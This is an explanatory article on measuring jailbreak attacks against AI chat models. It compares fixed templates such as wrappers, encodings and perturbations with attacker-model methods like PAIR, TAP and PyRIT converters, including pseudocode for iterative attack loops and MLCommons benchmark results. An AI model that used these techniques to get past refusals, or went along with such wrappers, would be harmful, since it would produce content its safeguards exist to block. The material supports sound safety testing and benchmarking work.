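# Fixed and model-generated adversarial prompts in AI safety testing: reproducibility, diversity, cost and comparability

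## How adversarial prompts become a safety score

Developers of AI chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. To check how well the refusals hold, safety testers reword a request that the model should refuse, send it to try to get past the refusal, and examine the response. The field calls this testing red teaming, and it calls an attack on a model's refusals a jailbreak. Testers report most results as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported ASR.

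Either a fixed template or an attacker model reworks a request into an adversarial prompt. A fixed template is a rule that turns a given request into the same text every time. An attacker model is a language model that writes new text each time, often using the results of earlier attempts. Both methods lead to a score expressed as a percentage, but whether the two scores are comparable depends on the steps that produced them.

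### From one request to a percentage

A test starts with a seed request, stated plainly, such as a request to write fake customer reviews for a restaurant. The tester transforms it into an adversarial prompt, which is the text sent to the target. The target is the model or deployed system under test, together with its settings: any standing instructions from the operator, the randomness of its word choice, and the maximum response length. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to standardise such tests, found that response length alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when scoring relied on simple text matching.

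Suppose the target responds with five reviews so absurd that no diner would believe them. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, must score the response as one or zero. A list of refusal phrases finds no refusal and counts the attack as a success. A person who asks whether the reviews could fool anybody counts it as a failure. Neither is mistaken, because they use different criteria. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm that would show which criterion was intended. On identical responses, the judges that Wan and colleagues compared gave attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

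If 100 seed requests go through the same steps and the judge returns a 1 for 37 of them, the ASR is 37%. To measure how much the attack contributed, testers also need to send the same 100 requests without it. If 30 succeed that way, the attack added seven percentage points, and if none do, it added all 37.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, builds this comparison into its test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took 264 seed requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and sent them to eight models whose parameters anyone can download. They sent each request both plain and transformed by known attacks, eleven of which they included in the results. The share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. However, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under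 attack, and the scores alone don't show why. Those models may have recognised the attacks and refused, or they may have produced nothing harmful because they couldn't understand the transformed text. The judge may also have failed to understand their responses.

The same results can produce different rates, depending on whether a paper counts responses or requests. Maple and colleagues divide the number of unsafe responses by the number of all responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that many jailbreak papers use, which counts a request as a success if at least one attempt on it succeeds. If 100 requests get five attempts each, and 20 of them yield two successes each while the other 80 yield none, the rate is 8% by response (40 out of 500) and 20% by request (20 out of 100).

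Both figures are called ASR, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. The per-request figure can be interpreted only alongside the attempt budget, the number of tries allowed on each request. With one try per request, it is a one-shot rate. If success on any of K tries counts, it is a best-of-K rate, which tends to rise with K even though the target stays the same.

### An attack as a function

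Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this chain into symbols, and the symbols help to locate the difference between a fixed template and an attacker model. Write L for the target and P for a seed request. An attack is a transformation τ (the Greek letter tau), which maps P to a new prompt τ(P). The target's response is L(τ(P)). The judge J looks at the response and at the original P, and returns 1 or 0. For n seed requests with one attempt each,

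ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

Sending the request plain is the special case in which τ leaves P as it was.

An attack method sits one level higher. It is a process, written 𝒯, that builds transformations out of three ingredients: a source model L₀ to develop them on, a set of prompts D₀ to practise with, and a judge J₀ to tell which attempts work:

𝒯 : (L₀, D₀, J₀) → {τ₁, …, τ_K}.

The source model may be the target or a stand-in for it. J₀ may be the judge that does the final scoring or a different one.

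With a fixed template, 𝒯 produces one τ before the test begins. That τ applies to every seed request and stays the same when the test is run on later models. With an attacker model, 𝒯 usually keeps running during the test. It makes a separate τ for each seed request, often in response to the target's replies, and a second run may make different ones. The notation has no separate symbol for the attacker model, which fits most naturally inside 𝒯. This is awkward because a lab can swap one attacker model for another and change the score while L, P and J stay the same.

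A transformation fixed in advance may still have been chosen through a long search. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attack prompts are fixed before they are sent to the targets. To choose them, Maple and colleagues tried the documented configurations of each attack on about 15 development requests (the D₀ of the notation) against three models (the L₀), had people and language models judge the responses (the J₀), and kept the configurations that scored highest. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, was later also one of the eight targets, and it had helped to write the prompts for one attack. The benchmark team kept it in and warned that its result may look worse than it should because the instrument was partly fitted to it. Any template that people chose for its success is likely to be partly fitted to the models it worked on in the same way.

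### What the percentage estimates

An attack success rate of 37 in 100 describes only the 100 requests tested, but almost everyone who runs a test wants to learn something broader. A developer wants to know how the model will handle harmful requests in general, and a buyer wants to know whether it is safer than a rival.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the gap with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, the trial's figures are estimates, and what doctors care about is the survival rate among all the patients who might take the drug. Statisticians call that underlying quantity the estimand. For a one-shot jailbreak test it is a probability:

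α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟.

Here 𝒟 is the whole range of harmful requests the tester has in mind, and s applies the tester's own definition of success without error. Testers have access to neither, so they use the 100 seed requests in place of 𝒟 and the judge J in place of s. Comparing two ASRs is therefore an indirect way of comparing two values of α, and the paper sets two conditions under which the comparison is sound.

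One requirement is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The jailbreak literature contains similar comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published one in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method's score was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second's was based on a single response. The first method may well be better, but these two scores are no evidence that it is.

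The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must measure the quantity it stands for. A poor set of seed requests alone can make an ASR invalid. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded with no attack at all, depending on the model. These rates overstate how unsafe the models are, because some of the requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. They found that complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Judges can also make ASRs invalid, especially when they err more often on one model's style of response than on another's.

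Running the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a test set gets into the next model's training data, the same prompts no longer measure the same thing. A valid comparison also does not always need the same procedure. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada has to use different prompts in English and French, under one shared definition of toxicity. So the fixed wording of templates and the changing wording of attacker models do not by themselves determine whether scores are comparable.

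### What it means to get the same result again

The terms for repeating a result are used inconsistently, partly because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped two of them in 2020. Under the current definitions in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and replicable if a different team can obtain it with materials it developed independently. A result is repeatable if the same team can obtain it again with the same setup. Older texts, including the definitions quoted in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, use "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round. All three definitions require agreement "with stated precision", so a lab that measures 37% one week and 36% the next may still have repeated its result, but it has to state beforehand how much difference it will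 accept.

In red teaming, a lab tests repeatability when it runs its own prompts again on the same target with the same judge. A second lab tests reproducibility if it uses the first lab's prompts, code and judge, and replicability if it writes its own version of the attack from only the published description. Outside labs often cannot get the original prompts, code and judge. *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark with a store of adversarial prompts, was built partly because many papers were published without their prompts, used closed code or relied on commercial models that kept changing.

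Attempts to reproduce published attacks have had mixed results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used an automated system to rebuild 30 attacks from their papers, along with the official code where a usable version existed, and ran them under matched settings. Sixteen scored above the published ASR and 14 below it, only two of them by more than ten points. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published ASRs for the attacks they adopted. They point to differing definitions of success and to newer targets that may resist old attacks better. The matched settings probably explain much of the difference, because an attack that another team has rebuilt successfully can still score quite differently on another target and under another judge.

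It also matters whether a repeated test reproduces the prompts, the responses or the score. The same prompts can produce different responses, and the same responses can be scored differently.

A fixed template produces identical prompts every time, but an attacker model generally does not unless testers store its prompts and replay them as a frozen set. Even then, the responses can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues sent one prompt twice to a model on their own machines, under settings that should have removed all randomness, and got two slightly different responses, possibly because of how the software split the model across several processors. Models that a company hosts can change far more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes stored prompts from GCG, an automated search for text that breaks refusals. After the prompts were released, their success rate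 on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. *SoK* (2025) therefore treats scores for hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements" rather than fixed properties of the model.

A different judge can give the same responses a different score. The score can also stay the same when the responses change. If 37 requests succeed on Monday and a largely different 37 succeed on Tuesday, the ASR is identical, but the results give a rather different picture of where the target is weak. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) allows for an even looser kind of agreement, in which the data and the analysis both differ and only the conclusion holds. That may be the right standard for an attacker model, because two runs that share no prompts could still support the same conclusion about which of two targets resists attack better.

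Changes in the score can be hard to interpret. MLCommons reported that unsafe responses rose by an average of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. The models, seed requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller rise as direct evidence of safer models. A lab that tries to change only the target model faces a narrower version of the same problem. Suppose its ASR falls from 37% to 20% when a new model comes out. If the lab used a fixed template, it knows the prompts were the same, but the new model may only have learned to recognise that template and may be just as vulnerable to other attacks. If it used an attacker model, it probably tested a wider range of wordings, but the attacker may have changed or happened to produce weaker prompts, so the fall may have little to do with the target.

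## Fixed attack templates

The simplest fixed template is a piece of text with a gap where a program inserts each request. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (Kim, Na and Choi, 2025) combines 20 templates with 22 requests to make 440 prompts. Anyone who has both lists can rebuild all 440 exactly without calling a model.

A fixed template can be a text with a gap to fill in or a rule, such as one that swaps letters according to a set table.

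### The main families

Most templates are wrappers, which leave the request readable and surround it with other text, such as a fictional scene, a role for the model to play or a rigid format for the answer. Encodings change how the request is written, for example with a cipher or look-alike characters, and the model has to decode it before answering. Perturbations are small edits to spelling, spacing or word choice. A model can still interpret the edited request, but a keyword filter may miss it.

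Testers can also combine these rules in a chain. A chain of deterministic rules is also deterministic as long as their order is fixed, because encoding a request and then wrapping it gives a different prompt from wrapping it and then encoding everything.

Random perturbation is a borderline case. A rule that misspells three words at random gives a new prompt on every run, but computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed. If the tester records the random seed, the program can repeat the same misspellings, and the rule becomes a fixed template with one extra input. Even with the same random seed, a software update can change the misspellings. Deleting a request can also change them in every later request if one stream of random numbers serves the whole list. Saving the finished prompts avoids both problems, although a score from one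 random seed still describes only one set of random misspellings.

Published categories do not always separate fixed text from model-written text, so readers have to check which kind a "template-based" attack uses. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the report on version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, lists PAIR as "template-based", although a language model writes PAIR's prompts.

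### What a lab can hold constant

A lab that wants to repeat a test next year should keep the finished prompts as well as the template, as *JailbreakBench* does in its public archive. It can also compute a hash of the prompt file, a short string that changes if any character in the file changes. A hash is especially useful for perturbations and encodings, because some depend on invisible or identical-looking characters that a text editor can replace without anyone noticing. Goel and colleagues recommend that auditors keep a registry of hashes. They also recommend a log of prompts, responses, times, model versions and attack settings, and a manifest of the seed requests, judge configuration and scoring rules.

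An attack's settings matter as much as the choice of attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target an invented alphabet through examples and then sends the request in that alphabet. They tried 36 combinations of how many letters the alphabet changed and how many examples the target saw, using the same 100 requests each time. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the ASR ranged from 0% to 81%, with a mean of about 16%. A score reported for bijection learning without the settings is therefore hard to reproduce.

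The 81% may also include requests that the target would have answered without the attack, because the setting that produced it left all 26 letters unchanged and the target received each request in ordinary spelling.

Labs have less control over the target model. Its responses can vary even at fixed settings, and its host can change it without notice. For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran their downloadable models through a hosting service, Together AI. They lost two of their ten selected models because the service changed what it offered. The service also ran a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-7B under a slightly different name, which is probably one reason the team noticed only after the run that this model had helped write some of the prompts. For version 1.1, they plan to match models by their saved weights, not by the names services give them.

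### MLCommons 0.5: measuring the drop

For version 0.5 of the benchmark, Goel and colleagues took 1,200 seed requests from AILuminate, MLCommons's existing safety test, and sent them unaltered to 39 text models. They then applied each of 19 known attacks to every request and sent the results to the same models. The share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop that MLCommons calls the resilience gap.

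Each model also received one grade for the plain requests and another for the attacks. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. The other grades depend on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference model. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns a "Poor". 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade for the attacks than for the plain requests.

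The size of the drop depended heavily on which attacks were in the set, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics". The two strongest attacks had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, but the benchmark weighted them all equally, so adding a few more weak attacks would have made every model look safer. *Jailbreak Foundry* found the same dependence among the 30 attacks it rebuilt. The ASR on a single model could range from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, and a style of wrapper that worked on one model could be nearly useless on another. A tester therefore cannot just find the strongest template and use it on every model.

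### Version 0.7: a reason for each choice

Many benchmarks don't clearly explain why they chose their attacks, according to *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026; MLCommons version 0.7). Well-known role-play templates tend to crowd out less visible methods such as encodings. Without that explanation, an auditor cannot tell what the test left out, and if the next edition uses different attacks, a better score may reflect only the change in attacks.

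Their answer is to sample from a taxonomy, which sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and not by the harm it asks for. It has four families:

- perturbation, which changes the surface of the text
- encoding abuse, which changes its representation and includes rigid containers such as data formats
- overt carriers, such as role-play and direct attempts to override the model's rules
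- composition and ordering, which depends on how the parts of the prompt are arranged

One taxonomy divides attacks into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms. To build it, the team collected attacks from research databases and practitioners' lists covering 2015 to 2025, sorted them into a draft tree, and revised the tree until each attack had exactly one place.

Without the one-place rule, one lab could file a prompt as an encoding and another could file it as a role-play, so they could report different success rates for encodings even if their responses were identical. The team also wants to add new branches for new attacks and leave old attacks where they are, so that a category means the same thing in each release.

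Testers can use the taxonomy to decide where to look for attacks, but they still have to turn each mechanism into prompts. In a summary of the lessons from this work, MLCommons (2026) recommends auditable code, deterministic transformations and documented parameters. It also recommends several variants of each mechanism, with written rules for selecting them, so that results stay comparable over time. The methodology allows open-source models to help craft attacks, provided people check the output and the models that write attacks are kept separate from the models under test. The benchmark can therefore contain model-written prompts, but the team fixes their wording before the test.

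Selecting templates from a taxonomy is considerably better than picking well-known attacks, but it has limits. The taxonomy leaves out prompts that mix several mechanisms with none clearly dominant, although real attackers can use them. It also spreads the test across documented mechanisms without matching how often attackers use each one. Goel and colleagues wanted a selection that represented attacks in actual use, which requires frequency data that a taxonomy alone cannot provide.

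Maple, Tapwal and colleagues published no comparative scores with version 0.7 because they had not analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack. A judge's average reliability can hide a serious failure on one type. For example, a judge that is accurate on ordinary English but cannot decode a cipher will mark harmful responses in cipher as safe, so the target will appear to resist encoding attacks that in fact worked.

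### Version 1.0: the first full results

MLCommons published scores again in October 2026, with version 1.0, which used fewer requests, attacks and models than version 0.5.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Attacks in the results | 19 | 11 |
| Text models tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Safe responses to plain requests | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe responses under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
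| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged as unsafe | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Maple and colleagues implemented at least one attack from each of the eight categories, though not from all 17 mechanisms. They had to drop the only content framing and deception attack because of a limitation in the judge. Among the remaining seven categories, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses most often, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. The rates for encodings, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

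The figure for encodings may be low partly because some models could not decode the requests. A more capable successor might decode them, comply, and so score worse on the same prompts.

The average also still depends heavily on which attacks are selected. The eleven attacks have roughly equal weight, so replacing one that succeeds 12.0% of the time with one that succeeds 35.7% of the time would raise the average by about 2.2 percentage points, more than a quarter of the 7.57-point resilience gap.

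The breakdown by type of harm uses only 192 responses to plain requests for each type. Violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate for these requests, 1.56% (three responses), and the largest rise under attack, to 16.67%. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusals to overcome where models refuse most reliably. That is plausible, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain because the starting rate is based on three unsafe responses.

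The judge remains the weakest part of the test. In version 1.0 it is a group of models, and Maple and colleagues measured its errors on human-labelled responses. They report one pair of error rates for all attack types combined, so the question that held back the scores in version 0.7 is still unanswered.

The published error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe would report at least 37.9% unsafe even if every response were safe, yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% under attack. The judge must have made this error much less often in the benchmark than on the labelled set, so its accuracy varies a great deal with the kind of response. Perhaps the labelled responses were harder to assess because fewer of them were plain refusals. The labelled set also had no examples of two of the attacks, and after a trial on 40 responses, one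 person labelled the rest.

Outside labs cannot easily investigate this. MLCommons has kept its attack strings private since version 0.5 to avoid helping attackers, and Maple and colleagues add that developers could train their models on public prompts. They keep the prompts, code and responses for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Anyone else can write new attacks from the published categories but cannot rerun the original test. This secrecy probably keeps the prompts useful for longer, but it removes much of the advantage of fixed templates, which is that outsiders can check them.

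### Requests that do not fit

A template can be applied to any request, including those it doesn't suit. A wrapper designed for questions reads oddly around an instruction to write fake restaurant reviews, and a rule that disguises certain words has no effect on a request that contains none of them. If the target refuses the resulting prompt, the tester learns little about how it would respond to a version that suited the request.

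For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues dealt with this by selecting requests that would transform well. They tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by how many models had answered safely and took the top 75 for each type of harm. Two reviewers then chose 24 from each 75, favouring short, direct, grammatically clear requests. When an attack still produced an invalid or incomplete prompt, they replaced it with one from another attack in the same category.

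This makes comparisons between models cleaner, because fewer prompts fail for trivial reasons, but it makes the ASR a poorer estimate of how a model handles harmful requests in general. The 264 requests are not a random sample, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge. Real users send many long or awkward requests, which were less likely to be selected.

Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each template around each request, so that the request shaped several passages rather than filling a single gap. The model at first refused to write 119 of the 440 prompts, and the team had to revise the instructions in four stages before it produced them all. When then shown each finished prompt and asked which of the 22 requests it contained, GPT-4o chose correctly 86.59% of the time. An ordinary wrapper hardly needs this check, because it contains the request word for word. The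 check is also fairly lenient, since the same model wrote the prompts and identified the requests. The team released the prompts, so other labs can replay them exactly, but a lab that starts again from the same templates and requests will probably get different ones.

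## Prompts written by an attacker model: PAIR, TAP and rephrasing converters

GPT-4o wrote the 440 prompts for Kim and colleagues before any target responded. Other methods pass the target's response back to the attacker model, which writes another prompt. This feedback probably matters more for measurement than whether a person or a model wrote the text. A tester can save prompts written without feedback and send them to any number of targets, but prompts written with feedback depend partly on one target's responses.

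### Rewriting once, without feedback

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, rewrites prompts with converters, components that transform a prompt before the tool sends it. Microsoft's *Converters* listed 82 of them in May 2026, 63 of which turn text into other text. Some follow a rule. ROT13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Others call a language model to translate the request, change its tone or tense, or rephrase it. In the reference documentation, Microsoft gives these a setting called `converter_target`, which names the model that does the rewriting. Their structure is simple:

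```
for each seed request:
    prompt   = model(instructions, request)
    response = target(prompt)
    score    = judge(request, response)
```

The target's response goes only to the judge, so it cannot affect the prompt.

An older edition of Microsoft's *Converters* divides the text converters into "Non-LLM" and "LLM-based", but some of the non-LLM converters also produce different text on each run. That edition and a newer one both show how five converters that don't call a model changed the request "tell me how to cut down a tree". Three of the outputs are the same in both editions. The other two differ because one converter capitalises letters at random and the other draws the words in a random font unless the tester names one. By default, a converter that replaces letters with look-alike digits is deterministic, while one that substitutes regional slang is random. A tester who wants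 a fixed template therefore has to check each converter's settings.

Both editions also had GPT-4o rephrase the tree request. The results differed trivially, with one asking for the steps "to fell a tree" and the other for the steps "for felling a tree". Rephrasing can also change what a prompt asks for. In *Converters with LLMs*, an older Microsoft page, a model was asked for an angry version of a request to hear about the history of the United States. In its version, the speaker threatens to teach the reader that history, so the text no longer requests anything. If this happened to a harmful request, the target could respond harmlessly and appear to have resisted a harmful request it never received.

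Without feedback, the model cannot correct such a mistake. However, all the prompts exist before the test begins, so a person can read them and discard the bad ones. Microsoft prefers a rule to a model when either would work, because calling a model is much slower.

### Embedded Jailbreak Templates

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues presented the Embedded Jailbreak Template, in which a model works the request into several parts of an existing template. This is a compromise between filling a gap in a fixed text and having a model write the whole prompt. They argue that fixed texts produce prompts that are too alike, so a model trained or tested on them may do well on those prompts and badly on others. They also argue that a model writing the whole prompt may weaken or lose the request, especially for subjects such as child exploitation.

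To measure variety, the study used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then calculated how far apart the 22 prompts from each template were. On one measure, the spread was nearly six times as large for embedded templates (0.00548) as for fixed ones (0.00096). Some of this gap is unavoidable, because 22 copies of a long text that differ in one sentence will always be close together. The two groups also used different templates, so the study cannot separate the effect of embedding from that of the templates themselves.

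Kim and colleagues compared the attack strength of their prompts with that of WildJailbreak, a public collection of model-written prompts. GPT-4o graded each response from 1 (full refusal) to 4 (full compliance). The average was 2.40 for the embedded templates and 2.29 for WildJailbreak. Kim and colleagues call this average an ASR, but it is a mean grade, and a target that refused everything would score 1. WildJailbreak drew a larger share of top grades, which they attribute to its vaguer requests. It would therefore have scored higher if only full compliance had counted as success. They gave no such grades for ordinary fixed templates, so the comparison doesn't show whether embedding makes an attack stronger. GPT-4o also wrote the embedded prompts, responded to them and graded the responses, so the result may not hold for other models.

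Kim and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that generated collections can be unbalanced. GPT-4o sorted 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts by type of harm. Few were about adult content or child exploitation, and more were about cybercrime and illicit trade. The results were very similar across three batches of 500, although the same model sorted all three and could have repeated its mistakes. An embedded set avoids the imbalance because the tester chooses the requests and pairs each one with every template. It still needs templates where a request can be inserted in several places, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many templates don't allow this.

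### PAIR: revising after each response

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, adds feedback from the target. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* as a way to find readable adversarial prompts without access to a model's internals. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds and a judge scores the response. If the attack fails, the attacker model receives the response and score and writes a new prompt. Several of these exchanges, called streams, run in parallel.

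```
for each seed request:
    run 30 streams in parallel:
        history = empty
        repeat up to 3 times:
            prompt   = attacker(instructions, request, history)
            response = target(prompt)
            score    = judge(prompt, response)
            if score = 1: stop and record a success
            add prompt, response and score to history
    if no stream succeeds: record a failure
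```

The attacker model receives the whole history of its stream and writes a short assessment of the improvement with each prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, and used all three across the streams. Role-play was by far the most productive, accounting for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

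The 2024 revision of the paper uses Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker. The attacker runs at temperature 1 and the target at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and a setting of 0 removes most of the randomness. The target's responses stop at 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge is Llama Guard, an open safety classifier. With 30 streams of three rounds, each request gets up to 90 attempts, so the ASR is a best-of-90 rate. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round, and because the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop in streams of more than 50 rounds.

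The judge affects the search as well as the score. If it misses a success, the attacker model keeps revising a prompt that already worked. If it flags a harmless response, the search ends and the request wrongly counts as a success. This error becomes more likely with more attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a target that never produced anything harmful would still have about a 60% chance of being marked as jailbroken on each request within 90 attempts (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

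Chao and colleagues therefore wanted a judge with few false alarms. On 100 human-labelled examples, Llama Guard flagged 7% of the harmless responses and missed 47% of the successful attacks. GPT-4 missed only 7% of the attacks but flagged 16% of the harmless responses. PAIR recorded no successes on Claude 2.1 with a budget of 9,000 attempts (90 for each of 100 requests), so Llama Guard's false alarms must be much rarer for plain refusals.

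The same paper compares PAIR with ten popular templates written by people. On GPT-4, PAIR scored 48% and the templates scored 3%. Chao and colleagues warn that the comparison may unfairly favour the templates because they chose the most successful ones. But the difference in attempt budgets favours PAIR, because its figure is a best-of-90 rate while the templates' figure is the average of ten separate success rates. A best-of-ten rate for the templates would have been a closer match.

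### TAP: choosing which attacks continue

In PAIR, a failed attempt influences only the later prompts in its own stream. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which also uses the target's responses to decide which lines of attack to continue. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step.

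```
for each seed request:
    tree = one branch, with an empty history
    repeat up to 10 times (depth):
        attacker writes 4 prompts from each branch (branching)
        evaluator deletes prompts that have strayed from the request
        target responds to each remaining prompt
        evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10
        if any score = 10: stop and record a success
        keep the 10 highest-scoring branches (width)
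    if no score reaches 10: record a failure
```

The first deletion happens before the target receives anything. If an attempt to obtain fake restaurant reviews has become a question about writing honest ones, the evaluator removes it. The second deletion uses the target's responses and keeps the search from growing fourfold at every step. With Mehrotra and colleagues' defaults, one request can use at most 400 prompts (4 × 10 × 10). The attacker model is Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 is used for both of the evaluator's tasks. A single stream of PAIR is the special case in which the attacker model writes one prompt at a time and the evaluator deletes nothing.

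Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much each addition contributed, using 50 requests on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of them, compared with 48% without branching and 72% without the check for off-topic prompts. In PAIR's parallel streams, they found that many of the first prompts used nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts with an empty history. Branching gives the attacker model a wider range of histories to work from. The check helps because off-topic prompts can otherwise take up all ten places, and because having one in the history makes the next prompt more likely to be off-topic too.

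TAP relies on its judge even more than PAIR does. TAP beat PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo by 40 percentage points when GPT-4 scored the responses, but by 18 points when Mehrotra and colleagues judged them without knowing which method had produced each one. GPT-4 had also directed TAP's search, so the search may have favoured prompts whose responses GPT-4 overrated.

### The original success rates

The published rates are now mostly of historical interest, because the targets date from 2023 and 2024.

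| Target | PAIR, Chao and colleagues | PAIR, Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | – | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24% | 60% |

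The two sets of PAIR results are within eight points of each other wherever they overlap, but this is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it seems because the setups differed. Chao and colleagues used 100 requests from *JailbreakBench*, with Mixtral as the attacker model and Llama Guard as the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 requests from an older collection, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 misses far fewer successes than Llama Guard, which should raise Mehrotra and colleagues' success rate, but Vicuna was a weaker attacker than Mixtral in Chao and colleagues' tests, which should lower it. These two effects may have partly cancelled out.

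Mehrotra and colleagues describe Vicuna and GPT-4 as PAIR's defaults, probably because they followed an earlier version of the PAIR paper. Chao and colleagues list their target as "GPT-4", but the version number they give belongs to GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who matched the two papers by model name would compare Chao and colleagues' 48% with Mehrotra and colleagues' 60% for GPT-4, when the closer match is the latter's 44% for GPT-4 Turbo.

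### Why two targets receive different prompts

Suppose a lab runs PAIR on an old model and its successor, using the same attacker model, instructions and random seed. The first prompt in each stream can be the same for both models, because the attacker model has no responses to work from yet. If the old model then gives a partial answer and the new one refuses, the attacker model has a different history for each and writes different second prompts. By the third round, the prompts sent to the two models may have little in common.

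This would happen even if the attacker model involved no randomness. Write A for the attacker model with its instructions, P for the seed request, and x, r and s for the successive prompts, responses and scores. The prompt in round t is

xₜ = A(P, (x₁, r₁, s₁), …, (xₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)), where each rᵢ = L(xᵢ).

The target L appears in every term of the history, so changing the target can change every prompt after the first. In a sample run of another PyRIT attack, in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, the target responded to the first prompt with a drink recipe, and the attacker model named that drink in its second prompt. PyRIT can also run long conversations without feedback, by sending a prepared series of messages regardless of how the target responds.

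The targets also receive different numbers of prompts, because the search stops at the first success. TAP sent Vicuna an average of 11.8 prompts per request and Claude 3 Opus 116.2. A log from a weak target therefore consists mostly of early prompts, without the many late revisions found in a strong target's log.

A lab could save the prompts that worked on one target and replay them on another, but that measures something different from running a new attack. Mehrotra and colleagues took the 42 prompts with which TAP had succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo and sent them to Claude 3 Opus. Six (about 14%) worked, under a generous rule that counted a result as a success if GPT-4 judged it successful at least once in ten evaluations. A new TAP search against Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 60% of requests. The replayed prompts alone would have made Claude 3 Opus seem much more resistant to an adaptive attacker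 than it was.

Even when an attacker model's prompts depend on the target's responses, a lab can standardise the procedure by testing two targets with the same attacker model, instructions, judge and attempt budget. The ASR then estimates the probability that this search finds at least one success on a request. It has the same meaning for both targets, which satisfies the requirement Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. The ASR still depends on the attacker model as well as the target.

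### What another team needs for a rerun

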